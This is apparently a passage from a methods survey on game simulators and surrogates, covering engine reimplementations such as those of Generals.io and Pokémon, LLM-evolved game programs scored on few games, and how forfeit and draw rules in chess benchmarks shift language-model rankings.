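Ma and Wang (2026), in *Build, Don't Play*, extended the loop to the simulator for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a game in which eight players buy minions that then fight automatically. Over 20 days, language-model agents wrote a simulator, trained a program called TavernAgent in it, and entered successive versions in ranked games against people. They replayed the live games in the simulator and looked for differences. This led to 184 corrections: 46 to rules and card data, 14 to the simulated opponents, and most of the rest to the software that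 connected TavernAgent to the live game.

The tenth version of TavernAgent came first in 24.2% of its simulated test games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. In live play, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of these games, so the fall probably overstates the gap between simulated and live performance. But Ma and Wang also found a weakness in the early and middle game that had not shown up in the simulated test. At another stage, simulated and live results matched only because two errors cancelled out. The simulator's late-game opponents were too strong, and it also exaggerated how fast TavernAgent's own side grew.

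Training against opponents recalibrated to live games raised the share of first places from 20.9% to 27.2%, with the same starting point and training budget. That test used the simulator and similarly calibrated opponents, so it may favour the recalibrated version. TavernAgent's live rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 over 392 games, but the program, its opponents and the simulator were all changing, so the rise does not show how much the corrections contributed.

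By the end of the project, TavernAgent was among the top 100 players on its server. But its results with the game's 111 heroes, the characters players choose from, had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of human players. Some of its best heroes were ones that people consider weak. A designer who used it to decide which heroes are too strong for human players could therefore weaken the wrong ones.

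## Fast reimplementations of game engines

Many developers build a surrogate by rewriting a game's engine to run faster, and they intend to keep every rule.

Reinforcement learning can take millions of games, but engines written for people often run one game at a time. According to *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), running the game typically takes 50 to 90% of training time.

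In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewrote Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players spread armies across a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and try to capture the opponent's base. A turn in the browser lasts half a second. An older simulator ran 8,800 turns per second on a 64-thread machine. The rewrite ran 684,000 on the same machine and 42.8 million on one graphics processor, with 262,144 games running in parallel. The paper's agent takes about 730 turns to finish a game against itself, so the graphics processor can run about 59,000 games per second, compared with 12 for the older simulator.

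Training is slower than this, because a neural network has to choose the moves and learn from them. In one experiment, a training iteration of 262,144 turns took about nine seconds. The older simulator would have taken 30 seconds just to play those turns.

### Where a rewrite can differ

When Karten and colleagues had a language model write a version of a Pokémon card game, an early attempt contained rules from a different card game. Some rules are also hard to find in any manual. In the Atari game Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo from 15 blocks and loses a block for reversing the direction of an ice floe, but reversing no longer removes a block once the igloo is complete.

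Timing matters in Generals.io because both players move at once and the engine has to resolve their moves in some order. Each cell a player owns gains a unit every 50 turns, so an engine that added these units one turn late would change the outcome of some battles.

The standard Atari emulator gets its random numbers from uninitialised memory and hardware counters, while a modern rewrite uses explicit seeds. Games therefore play out differently on the two even if the rules are identical, which makes the two hard to compare move by move.

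A reimplementation can also end games differently from the live game. In training, Straka and colleagues stopped games after 2,048 turns and gave both players zero. Live games also end when a player resigns or loses the connection. Of 10,000 recorded games, 3,764 ended by resignation. The agent's only loss in 23 games against an earlier bot came from a connection failure, which cannot happen in the simulator.

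### Replaying recorded games

To check the rewrite, Straka and colleagues replayed those 10,000 games, drawn at random from ranked play, in both the rewrite and the game's own replay engine. They compared the owner and army size of every cell after each of 3.9 million turns. Everything matched until the final capture, after which the original engine still adds that turn's new units and the rewrite does not, a difference that doesn't affect who wins. No game showed any other mismatch, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of such ranked games would show one.

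The starting board is the only random part of Generals.io, and each replay file already contains it, so the replays test everything except board generation. Separate tests check the board generator, including whether it places the bases far enough apart. The replay sample also left out games from two weekends with optional map features.

The recorded games come from people and bots who were trying to win. All 1,136 of the agent's own ranked games that contained any moves also replayed perfectly. Straka and colleagues add that the agent's live record would have exposed any rule difference that matters for play. This is weaker evidence than the replays, because a small fault in the training engine could have lowered the agent's win rate, which was 82.5% over 1,147 rated games, without anyone noticing.

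### Four levels of checks

Karten and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to translate five programs: a Game Boy emulator running Pokémon Red, the Pokémon battle simulator Showdown, the card game Pokémon TCG Pocket, Pong, and HalfCheetah, a physics simulation of a running robot. Showdown has more than 100,000 lines of code, and its training speed rose from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million. The emulator became only 1.5 times faster. Each translation cost between 5 cents and about 6 dollars in model use.

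The language model had to pass four levels of checks and repair the code after each failure. The last column shows where it caught the bugs in the Showdown translation:

| Level | Check | Share of bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Components | Does each part work correctly on its own? | 68% |
| 2. Interactions | Do the parts work correctly together? | 24% |
| 3. Full games | With the same seeds and moves, do both engines give the same observations, rewards and endings at every step? | 8% |
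| 4. Transfer | Does a trained agent score the same in both engines? | – |

The levels run in order, so many of the bugs caught at level 1 would also have shown up in full games. Catching them early helps because the failed test points to the faulty part. When the model tried to translate HalfCheetah with only full-game comparisons, it had not succeeded after 42 attempts. The comparisons showed that the robot moved wrongly, but the model could not trace this to errors such as a force with the wrong sign. With all the levels, component tests caught these errors and the translation took five attempts. For Pong, the difference was only 15 attempts against 13.

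These checks cannot find errors in the original. For the card game, the original was a Python program that Karten and colleagues had built from rules published on the web, so a match with it doesn't show that either version plays like the commercial game. As with the Hearthstone simulator, the reference is itself a surrogate. *SimVerity* (2026) reports an example outside games. Across 160 test points, two simulators agreed whenever both could give a verdict, but they had the same failures when compared with a physical deployment.

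### Scoring each agent in both engines

For level 4, Karten and colleagues trained ten agents in each engine and scored every agent in both. The table shows the average scores of the agents trained in the rewrites. The margin is the largest difference the researchers would treat as equivalent.

| Program | Score in rewrite | Score in original | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28.23 | 28.22 | +0.01 | 1.0 |
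| Pokémon Red | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| Pokémon battles | 40.6% | 40.6% | 0.0 points | 2 points |
| Pokémon card game | 58.3% | 55.8% | +2.5 points | 5 points |
| HalfCheetah | 1,026 | 1,133 | −107 | 100 |

Karten and colleagues report that all five reimplementations passed an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. HalfCheetah's gap of 107 exceeds its margin of 100, so it cannot have passed. Scores varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of about 600, so the result is inconclusive and does not prove a fault.

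The card game is a borderline case. If the scores in the two engines are treated as independent samples, the data are still compatible with a gap of about 7 points. A paired test on the difference between each agent's two scores could be more precise, since an agent that does well in one engine probably does well in the other.

The Pokémon battles give the clearest result. The agents trained in Showdown also had the same win rate in both engines, 31.3%, but they were clearly worse than the agents trained in the rewrite, even though the training settings were identical. Karten and colleagues define the gap between two simulators as the difference in quality that comes from training in one instead of the other. By that definition, the gap here is nine points. The transfer test instead measures whether a finished agent's score depends on the engine.

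Training an agent in the rewrite and testing it in the original catches different faults from doing the reverse. If the rewrite contains a bug that gives away free points, an agent trained there will probably learn to exploit it and do worse in the original. An agent trained in the original never encounters the bug during training, so testing it in the rewrite may not reveal the fault. If the rewrite lacks a useful move, the agent trained in the original loses points in the rewrite, while the agent trained in the rewrite never learned the move and may score the same in both.

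### How many games equivalence takes

A comparison of two engines may find no difference because it used too few games. If an agent wins 50% of its games in one engine and 52% in the other, a standard test at the 5% level with 100 games in each engine detects the difference only about 6% of the time.

The number of games needed per engine is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

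where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The squared sum is 7.85, so

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4996}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800.$$

Detecting a difference of one point takes four times as many games, about 39,000 per engine, while five points takes about 1,600.

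Finding no difference after 9,800 games doesn't show that the engines are equivalent, because the test misses a true two-point difference one time in five. An equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 10,700 games per engine for 80% power if the true win rates are equal, and about 31,000 if they differ by one point.

The reimplementation can play these games in moments, so the original engine is the bottleneck. The recorded Generals.io games last 388 turns on average, or a little over three minutes on the live server. Playing 9,800 of them there one after another would take 22 days.

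Using the same random numbers in both engines saves most of this work, because most games then end the same way. If the result changes in 4% of games, 3% in one direction and 1% in the other, about 780 pairs of games are enough to detect the two-point difference. Comparing the engines step by step can take even fewer games, because a single mismatch proves they differ, but it finds only faults in positions the games reach.

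### What random moves leave out

Games played with random moves are easy to generate, but they reach few of the positions that matter for comparing a reimplementation with the original engine. Suppose a faulty rule applies only after a player has made ten correct choices in a row, each from five possible moves. Random play reaches that point in about one game in 9.8 million, so a test with 100 random games will almost certainly miss the fault, even though a trained agent might trigger it in every game.

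In Generals.io, an untrained agent rarely captures the opponent's base when the two bases are the normal distance apart, so Straka and colleagues began training with them two to six cells apart. For the same reason, random games on full-sized boards would hardly ever test how the engine handles a capture, which is how the game is won.

Training also steers an agent toward faults in the reimplementation that raise its score, so the error can be much larger in the agent's own games than in random games. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent may reveal differences that their transfer test missed, and they recommend repeating the test as agents improve. Their Pokémon agents won less than half of their games against a simple scripted opponent, so the identical win rates are weak evidence that the engines agree in the positions that strong players reach.

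### Games that are equally hard to learn

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the game logic of 45 Atari games from scratch instead of emulating the console. It doesn't copy the console's exact hardware timing, because that would slow down a graphics processor and make the games hard to modify. Each of the 15 games benchmarked runs at a million steps per second or more, while the fastest conventional emulator tested reached 360,000.

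They write that small differences in implementation or random numbers prevent agents from transferring directly between independent simulators. They give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result. The claim doesn't contradict the successful transfers by Karten and colleagues, whose rewrites reproduced the original engines almost step by step.

JAXtari's aim is "learning task parity": games that are easy to learn in the original should be easy in the rewrite, and hard ones should stay hard. The validation has four stages:

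1. A language model writes a specification from the official documentation and the original manuals.
2. Another language model looks for rules missing from the code and for code that no rule explains.
3. Human experts check the findings and play both versions side by side. In this way they confirmed the free reversals in Frostbite.
4. Standard reinforcement learning agents train in both versions, and the developers compare their learning curves.

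In the 15 games, agents that learned from the screen image improved in similar ways in both versions, learning Pong quickly and making little progress in Montezuma's Revenge. But Delfosse and colleagues claim only that final scores are of the same order of magnitude, so an agent could still score several times as much in one version as in the other.

The standards therefore support different claims:

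| Evidence | Supported claim | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical boards throughout recorded games | The rewrite applies the same rules in games like these | Starting boards and situations missing from the recordings |
| Equal scores for a transferred agent | The rewrite gives this agent the right score, within the margin | Stronger agents, which reach other positions |
| Similar learning curves | An algorithm that can learn the rewrite can probably learn the original | The score or rank of any particular agent |

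A developer who picks the best of 1,000 agents in JAXtari still has to test it in the original game. Delfosse and colleagues warn against treating JAXtari as a replacement for evaluation in an exact emulator. The evidence for using it even to compare learning algorithms is limited, since the learning curves come from a single algorithm with three runs per game.

### Planet Wars, simplified on purpose

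In Planet Wars, players send fleets to conquer planets. An earlier implementation ran about one game per second. *Efficient Evolutionary Methods for Game Agent Optimisation* (Lucas, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version that runs at more than 10 million steps per second. It removes neutral planets and ship travel time, limits players to five actions, and ends every game after 200 steps. *Game AI Research with Fast Planet Wars Variants* (2018) describes a fuller version with sixteen adjustable parameters, which is about ten times slower.

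The missing features affect strategy. Invading a neutral planet uses up ships without weakening the opponent, so players often wait for the opponent to invade one, then attack it immediately. An agent tuned on the simplified game never faces this choice. Lucas and colleagues expected the omissions to reduce the range of skill in the game, but left the comparison for later work.

They did measure the effect of one small change in scoring. Players move ships between planets through a reserve. One version of the game counts ships in the reserve towards the score. The other doesn't, so moving ships looks like a loss until they arrive. An agent that planned ten steps ahead beat one that planned five steps ahead by 84 games to 16 when the reserve counted, and by 100 to 0 when it didn't. The ranking of the two agents stayed the same, but the weaker one looked much worse when the reserve didn't count.

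A parity test would be pointless here, because the differences are deliberate. Lucas and colleagues used the simplified game to compare optimisers that had only 288 noisy games to tune an agent. The best methods found settings that won about 75% of games against a fixed opponent, while a simple genetic algorithm's settings won about 51%. That comparison only requires the game to resemble other noisy tuning problems. It does not show that the best settings found, which planned 10 to 15 steps ahead, are also best in the full game, where ships take time to arrive.

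### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state what they use a simulator for. *Solving a simulator* means finding the best possible agent for it, such as the strongest Go program. Researchers may then run thousands of copies of the simulator, reset the game to any state and keep only the best agent. When they use a simulator *as a proxy for learning in deployment*, they want to know how an algorithm would learn in a place such as a water treatment plant. There is only one plant, and mistakes made while learning have real consequences, so the experiment should use a single copy of the simulator and count all the rewards the agent receives during training.

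Fast engines suit the first purpose much better. The Generals.io rewrite runs a single game at 16,000 turns per second on a graphics processor, about 15 times as fast as the older simulator does. Nearly all of its remaining speed comes from running copies of the game in parallel, which a proxy experiment does not allow. Algorithms can also depend on these copies to learn quickly. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PQN, a reinforcement learning method designed for parallel games, on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, and it learned much more slowly with one copy than with 128.

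Vandergrift and colleagues treat training an agent in a faithful simulator and then deploying it in the real world as a separate use, known as sim2real. Straka and colleagues did something similar when they entered their agent on the live server, which works only if the two engines have matching rules. The Planet Wars study fits another use that Vandergrift and colleagues mention briefly, in which one simulator stands in for others that researchers want to solve.

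## Game programs written by language models and ranked on a few games

When an engine is slow and nobody has rewritten it, a developer can still save time by playing fewer games. The surrogate then has the real rules and the real clock, and its errors come from how many games it plays and against whom. Surrogates of this kind are common in searches where a language model writes the game-playing programs. The usual loop has four steps:

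1. Pick a program from an archive, usually one with a high score.
2. Give a language model the code, the rules and the latest results, and ask for a better version.
3. Play a few games with the new version.
4. Store it with its score and return to step 1.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used this loop to prepare for a competition in maritime capture the flag. Two teams of three boats play for ten minutes on a field of 160 by 80 metres. A team scores by taking the opponents' flag and carrying it to one of its own corners, and boats can tag intruders in their own half to put them temporarily out of play. The agents that Li and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning did no better than handwritten programs, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite the handwritten programs, which are 500 to 1,700 lines long. The language models added new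 tactics, such as simulating the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible headings.

A benchmark of 200 games took about ten hours, or about three minutes per game. During the search, a new program played only three games against each opponent. With the five opponents present at the start, that makes 15 games, which would take about 45 minutes at the same speed.

### How much three games reveal

If a program wins half its games against an opponent, the standard error of its measured win rate is 29 percentage points after 3 games, 11 after 20 and 8 after 40. When two programs with long-run win rates of 60% and 40% each play three games, the worse one scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie 28% of the time.

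The standard error of a 15-game score is about 13 points. Fifteen games are enough to weed out terrible programs, but not to pick the best of many good ones. If 400 programs all won exactly half their games in the long run, the best 15-game score among them would average 13 wins, or 86%, which is the optimiser's curse again. A lucky score also affects later rounds of this loop, because the program stays in the archive as a likely parent and later programs have to beat its inflated score.

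In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.11 (p = 0.69) between programs' scores from three games and their scores from 20 to 40 games. They don't report the sample size, but these figures imply about 15 programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.43 to 0.59. The three-game score could therefore be worthless or a moderately good predictor of the score from more games.

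Noise alone would produce a low correlation between 15-game and 100-game scores. If the programs' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation should be about 0.55. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it should be about 0.25. The same number of games therefore ranks programs less reliably late in a search, when most remaining candidates are about equally strong.

### More games or more opponents

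Playing more games against the same opponents removes only part of the error. Suppose a developer draws $m$ opponents at random from those the program will eventually face and plays $n$ games against each. If the program's true win rate varies between opponents with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over its win rates $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mn}}.$$

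If a program wins half its games overall and its win rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across opponents, $w$ is 0.16. With five opponents, the standard error of its measured overall win rate is 17 points after 3 games against each, 14 after 20, and 13 after an unlimited number. Playing 3 games against each of 33 opponents, which is about as many games in total as 20 against each of five, would reduce the standard error to 7 points.

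The formula is too optimistic for a program that a search has tuned to its five opponents. The program's score against them is biased upwards, and playing more games only makes the estimate of that biased score more precise.

The win rates of the handwritten programs in the capture-the-flag study depended heavily on the opponents. The programs won between 85% and nearly all of their games against the strongest bot that comes with the platform. But on a benchmark of ten opponents, the best of them had a combined score of 0.145, which means it won at most 21% of its games.

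### A pool that grows with the search

Li and colleagues made three changes to the basic loop in their system, FAMOU. The first change added a second stage of scoring. Every 50 iterations, the three leading candidates play 20 games against each opponent, which reduces the standard error over five opponents to 5 points. This stage can reveal that a leading program scored well by luck, but it doesn't retest good programs that bad luck kept out of the top three.

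They also add each new champion to the opponent pool with a high weight, so later programs have to do well against it and the original five.

The third change, called weakness pressure, doubles the weight of the opponent against which the champion has its lowest win rate. With five equally weighted opponents, that opponent's weight rises from 20% to 40% and the others drop to 15% each. If a program wins 80% of its games against the other four and 30% against this one, its score falls from 70% to 60% without any change to its code, so scores from before and after the reweighting are not comparable. The rule also needs a limit, because doubling the same weight three times in a row would raise it to 160% and make the others negative.

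Weakness pressure depends on accurate scores. If a program wins half its games against each of the five opponents and plays three quick games against each, about half the time it will lose all three to at least one of them. A system that relied on those games would often direct the search at a weakness that does not exist.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems that evolve code. Neither system adds its champions to the pool or confirms scores with more games during the search. OpenEvolve keeps a single population of programs and a fixed evaluator. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes the other system, which rejects near-copies of earlier programs to save evaluations.

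Each system ran three times with each language model, for 400 iterations. The final programs played 20 games against each of the original five opponents and each of five others that the search had not used.

| System | Language model | Combined score | Wins against familiar opponents | Wins against unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek | 0.526 | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| FAMOU | Gemini | 0.505 | 77.6% | 53.0% |
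| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.437 | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini | 0.319 | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.382 | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini | 0.257 | 45.2% | 26.2% |

ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek did best against the five familiar opponents, at 78%, slightly ahead of FAMOU. Against unfamiliar opponents, it won little more than half as many games as FAMOU with the same language model. Playing more games against the original five would only have confirmed the first result.

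The difference of 27.5 points against unfamiliar opponents is about five standard errors, even with only three runs per system. The difference in combined score is only about two standard errors. The unfamiliar opponents may be stronger, since all six win rates were lower against them, but every system faced the same ten. Growing the pool also did not remove the dependence on familiar opponents. With Gemini, FAMOU's win rate still fell by 25 points against unfamiliar opponents, more than either other system's.

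FAMOU played more games than the other systems because Li and colleagues gave each system the same number of iterations, not the same amount of computing. They also didn't include a simple baseline, which is a reason for caution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared specialised systems with two simple methods, one of which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the specialised system in every setting tested.

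The combined score can also rank programs differently from the competition. It weights the win rate at 70% and the average margin at 30%, but the competition ranks teams by total captures. A program that wins every game 1–0 has a combined score of 0.76. One that wins 60% of its games 5–0 and loses the rest 0–1 scores 0.58, although it makes three times as many captures.

In the competition, a program from FAMOU came third in simulation and first in the round robin with real boats. This was a stronger test than the team's own benchmark because the opponents came from other teams, but it tested only one FAMOU program.

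### Removing one change at a time

To find out which of the three changes mattered, Li and colleagues reran FAMOU with Gemini, leaving out one change at a time and then all three.

| Version | Combined score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.521 | – | – |
| No growing pool | 0.450 | −0.071 | 0.084 |
| No second stage of scoring | 0.385 | −0.136 | 0.002 |
| No weakness pressure | 0.424 | −0.097 | 0.160 |
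| None of the three | 0.432 | −0.089 | 0.020 |

Removing the second stage reduced performance the most, as one would expect if three-game scores are unreliable. The resulting version did worse than the version with none of the changes, perhaps because it chose new opponents and weights from noisy results.

But each row is a single run. In the main experiment, the full system's combined score had a standard deviation of 0.108 between runs, so two runs of the same system would typically differ by more than most of the differences in the table. The p-values don't account for this variation because they compare two finished programs across ten opponents. A low value shows that one program is better than the other, but not that the missing change is the reason. Li and colleagues call the results suggestive.

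### Other ways to choose opponents

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the opponent pool on a larger scale in Core War, where programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. They used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve a program against each of 294 human-written programs. Of the human-written programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them.

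They then ran 96 searches over several rounds, in which each new program fought earlier champions. The programs improved from round to round against a test set of 317 human programs, even when they faced only the latest champion. Keeping the last ten champions in the pool instead of one led to 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Without a memory of earlier champions, a search can go around such a cycle and appear to improve, because each new program beats the one before.

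Rules for admitting programs to the pool can also admit programs that won by luck. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model keeps revising a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against opponents drawn from the main pool, and the program then joins that pool. If each test had 20 games, a program with a 50% chance of winning each game would pass 13% of the time. Over ten tests, with revisions that didn't change its chance of winning, it would have a 76% chance of passing at least once.

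The weights given to the opponents determine what kind of program does well. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write programs for rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. Each new program played against a mixture of earlier ones, weighted by a Nash equilibrium computed from their results against each other. The paper tested the final mixture against 43 programs from past competitions.

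In one version, the language model revised a program only until it stopped losing to the mixture, up to ten times. The resulting strategies won an average of 160 points per match against the outside programs. In another version, the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve kept optimising the score against the mixture, and its strategies won an average of only 51. The largest average loss to any one outside program was 38 points in the first version and 25 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs lose their weight in the mixture, so a new program gains little from learning to exploit them. As with the poker strategies, the comparison depends on the standard used, because the second version was optimised for safety while the average against outsiders rewards exploiting weak play.

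Kumar and colleagues also tried evaluating programs without playing any games. They trained a linear model to predict, from a numerical summary of a program's source code, the share of the 317 human programs that it would beat or tie. The predictions explained 46% of the variance (a correlation of 0.68). They suggest using such a model to filter candidates before the simulation, but did not test how accurate it remains once a search optimises against it.

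### Keeping the reference opponent hidden

*OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) gave twelve language models five attempts each to improve programs for Breakthrough (a race to get one piece to the opponent's home row), Othello, Hex, Connect 4 and the number puzzle 2048. The models started from a deliberately weak program in one set of experiments and from a competent one in the other. Three games decided the score of each edit. After the fifth edit, a fixed rule chose one version, which then played three sets of 50 games: one under the conditions of the search, one with new openings or random seeds, and one under harder conditions.

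During the search, the language model saw the current code, the rules, the win rate or score with a confidence interval, game lengths, move times, errors and short records of sample games. It did not see the source code of the reference program used as the opponent, the final games and their openings, or the solver's verdicts on individual moves, so it could not write code for particular test openings or look up the opponent's next move.

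A program could still adapt to the way its opponent played. In Connect 4, five language models each raised their program's win rate against a reference opponent that searches only to a limited depth. Because Connect 4 is solved, Peng and Wang could also check how many of the moves were optimal. One of the five programs played fewer optimal moves than before, and two played the same number. Peng and Wang suggest that programs can win more by exploiting the opponent's limited search. Testing new openings against the same opponent would not reveal this.

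The paper doesn't report the three-game scores, so their distance from the final scores is unknown. For Connect 4, it compares 50 games played under the search conditions with 50 played from new openings. The differences range from −14 to +10 points and average zero over the twelve models, which is about what chance would produce. This comparison doesn't measure the selection gap, because both sets of games were played after the programs were chosen.

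The experiments with competent starting programs show how noisy even 50-game results are. In 47 of 60 cases, the final version was the unchanged starting program, and it was a harmful edit in only five. Yet the reported rates of degradation add up to 19 cases in which the final version scored below the starting program. In at least 14 of these, the language model had changed nothing, so the same program probably scored differently the second time. For Connect 4, Peng and Wang report that ten of the twelve models made the program worse, by 4 to 16 points. At a win rate of 20%, the difference between two 50-game results has a standard error of 8 points. If all twelve results were compared with the same measurement of the starting program, a score that was high by chance would make most of the models look harmful.

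Some of the successes are just as uncertain. In Breakthrough, the competent program won 12% of its games against the reference and the weak one won none. Two language models that started from the weak program ended up above the competent one, with eight wins in 50 games instead of six.

In Othello and Hex, neither the weak nor the competent program won any games against the reference used for calibration. When every candidate scores zero, the optimiser cannot use the scores to choose between them, as with the Doom surrogate at its lowest temperature. Peng and Wang judged the final programs in these games by how often they chose the same move as a much stronger program, but calculated this only afterwards, so it could not guide the search.

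Broken programs count as results in OptiArena. The archive keeps versions with syntax errors or a missing interface, as well as crashes, illegal moves and time-outs, and Peng and Wang repeat a run only if their own equipment failed. Of the 120 final programs in the two sets of experiments, 115 completed all 50 games with new openings or seeds. One Hex program completed 62% of its games, and one 2048 program completed 88%. A fault that stops a program in 12% of its games has a 68% chance of going unnoticed in three games, but a 0.2% chance in 50.

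## Chess results that simplified tests leave out

A chess game can end in checkmate, in one of several kinds of draw, or when a player runs out of time. A program can also lose by naming an illegal move or sending a reply that the referee cannot read. Simplified tests often drop some of these endings or change how many points they are worth. Researchers have published enough detail about several chess benchmarks to work out how much this changes the scores.

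### Illegal moves and unreadable replies

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play Black against an opponent that picks its moves at random. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had 13 models play one another, and in *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did the same with newer models. In all three benchmarks a model loses if it keeps failing to name a legal move, but the models get different amounts of help:

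| Benchmark | List of legal moves | Earlier moves shown | When bad replies lose the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | On request | None | After three in one turn, or after ten turns without a move |
| Liu and colleagues | Given to most models | The last ten | When the model fails to produce a legal move |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | None | All | After four in a row |

The number of attempts allowed per move strongly affects how often a model forfeits. Suppose a model makes 60 moves in a game, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being illegal. With three attempts per move it forfeits 38% of its games, and with four it forfeits 9%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has misread the board may well choose another illegal move. Feedback can help. Kolasani and colleagues' program repeats the illegal move and shows the position again,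 while Game Arena's only reports that the move is invalid.

Game Arena also has a poker competition, where a second illegal action in a row only makes the player check or fold. The player therefore loses at most one hand, whereas the same mistake in chess loses the whole game.

The results of three models from Kolasani and colleagues show what forfeits do to a ranking. Each model played 30 games, and a draw counts half. The last column is recalculated from the other results, leaving out the games lost through bad replies:

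| Model | Wins | Draws | Checkmated | Bad replies | Score | Score without forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 36.7% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 31.7% | 79.2% |

Leaving out the forfeits reverses the order of the three models. As with the dropped time-outs in Hex, the omission helps the player that fails most often, here DeepSeek-R1, which gains 47.5 points. Its official score is about half a standard error below o3-mini's, so their order there could be due to chance. Without forfeits, DeepSeek-R1 leads by about two and a half standard errors.

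The 79.2% figure is probably higher than DeepSeek-R1 would score if it never sent a bad reply. The model has more chances to send one in a long game, so the games that reach a proper end tend to be shorter, and short games against a random opponent are usually wins.

The score without forfeits is more useful to a developer who can add a layer that fixes the model's replies, while the official score is more useful to anyone who has to use the model as it is. Kolasani and colleagues tested such a layer. Models with this problem, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only proposed moves, and GPT-4.1-mini, which plays worse but follows instructions well, turned the proposals into replies. Every game then finished properly, and the win rates rose considerably.

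Small changes to the interface can shift the score. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% in the standard setup. It scored 96.7% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so the model only had to move.

Forfeits were common among these models, which date from 2025 or earlier. The 29 ranked models without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games on average, compared with 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. The benchmark cannot rank another 35 models because they scored zero and bad replies caused all of their losses. In ChessArena, a few models did worse than random play, mainly because of forfeits.

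A test on single positions makes illegal moves look much less serious. Liu and colleagues also gave models 1,000 separate positions and used a chess engine to compare the winning chances after the chosen move with the average over all legal moves. An illegal move counts as a winning chance of zero. A model that names an illegal move in 5% of positions and otherwise picks moves 30% better than average would score 0.95 × 30% − 5%, or 23.5% better than average. But without retries, it would reach the end of a 40-move game only 13% of the time.

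Kolasani and colleagues treat technical failures, such as a model taking too long to answer, separately from bad replies. They exclude games with these failures when the opponent is random, to see the model's behaviour more clearly. They include them when the opponent is Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength, because a real user would encounter them too. They noticed that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort. Their finding that more effort raises scores by up to 20% comes from games against the random opponent, so it excludes the games that timed out.

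### Draws and move limits

Kolasani and colleagues count a game as a draw if it is unfinished after 100 moves by each side. Qwen2.5-Max's games lasted an average of 197 half-moves (moves by one player) out of a possible 200, so nearly all of its 29 draws must have come at or close to the limit. It never checkmated an opponent that plays random moves, yet it ranks above DeepSeek-R1, which did so seven times. If reaching the limit counted as a loss, Qwen2.5-Max would score close to zero and DeepSeek-R1 at least 23.3%.

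*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models get better through experience. In the chess experiments, a model plays a weakened version of Stockfish, a very strong open-source engine. After each round, the model reviews its training games and rewrites the notes and programs it will use in the next. A draw earns half a point. The model earns nothing if the game reaches 300 half-moves, it uses up its budget of calls, or a tool times out.

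In the round labelled checkpoint 6, one of Claude Fable 5's games reached the 300-half-move limit and scored zero. The model then changed the chess engine it had already written so that the engine would accept a draw more readily as the limit approached. The new version valued a draw at 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) at half-move 170, rising to 900, about the value of a queen, at half-move 280.

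The rule came into play in a held-out game at checkpoint 18. The engine held a draw from move 114 until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124, then won by checkmate on move 136, about 15 moves before the limit. Singh and colleagues attribute the win to Stockfish's error and say the rule kept the game going until then. We can't tell from one game how many points the rule earned overall.

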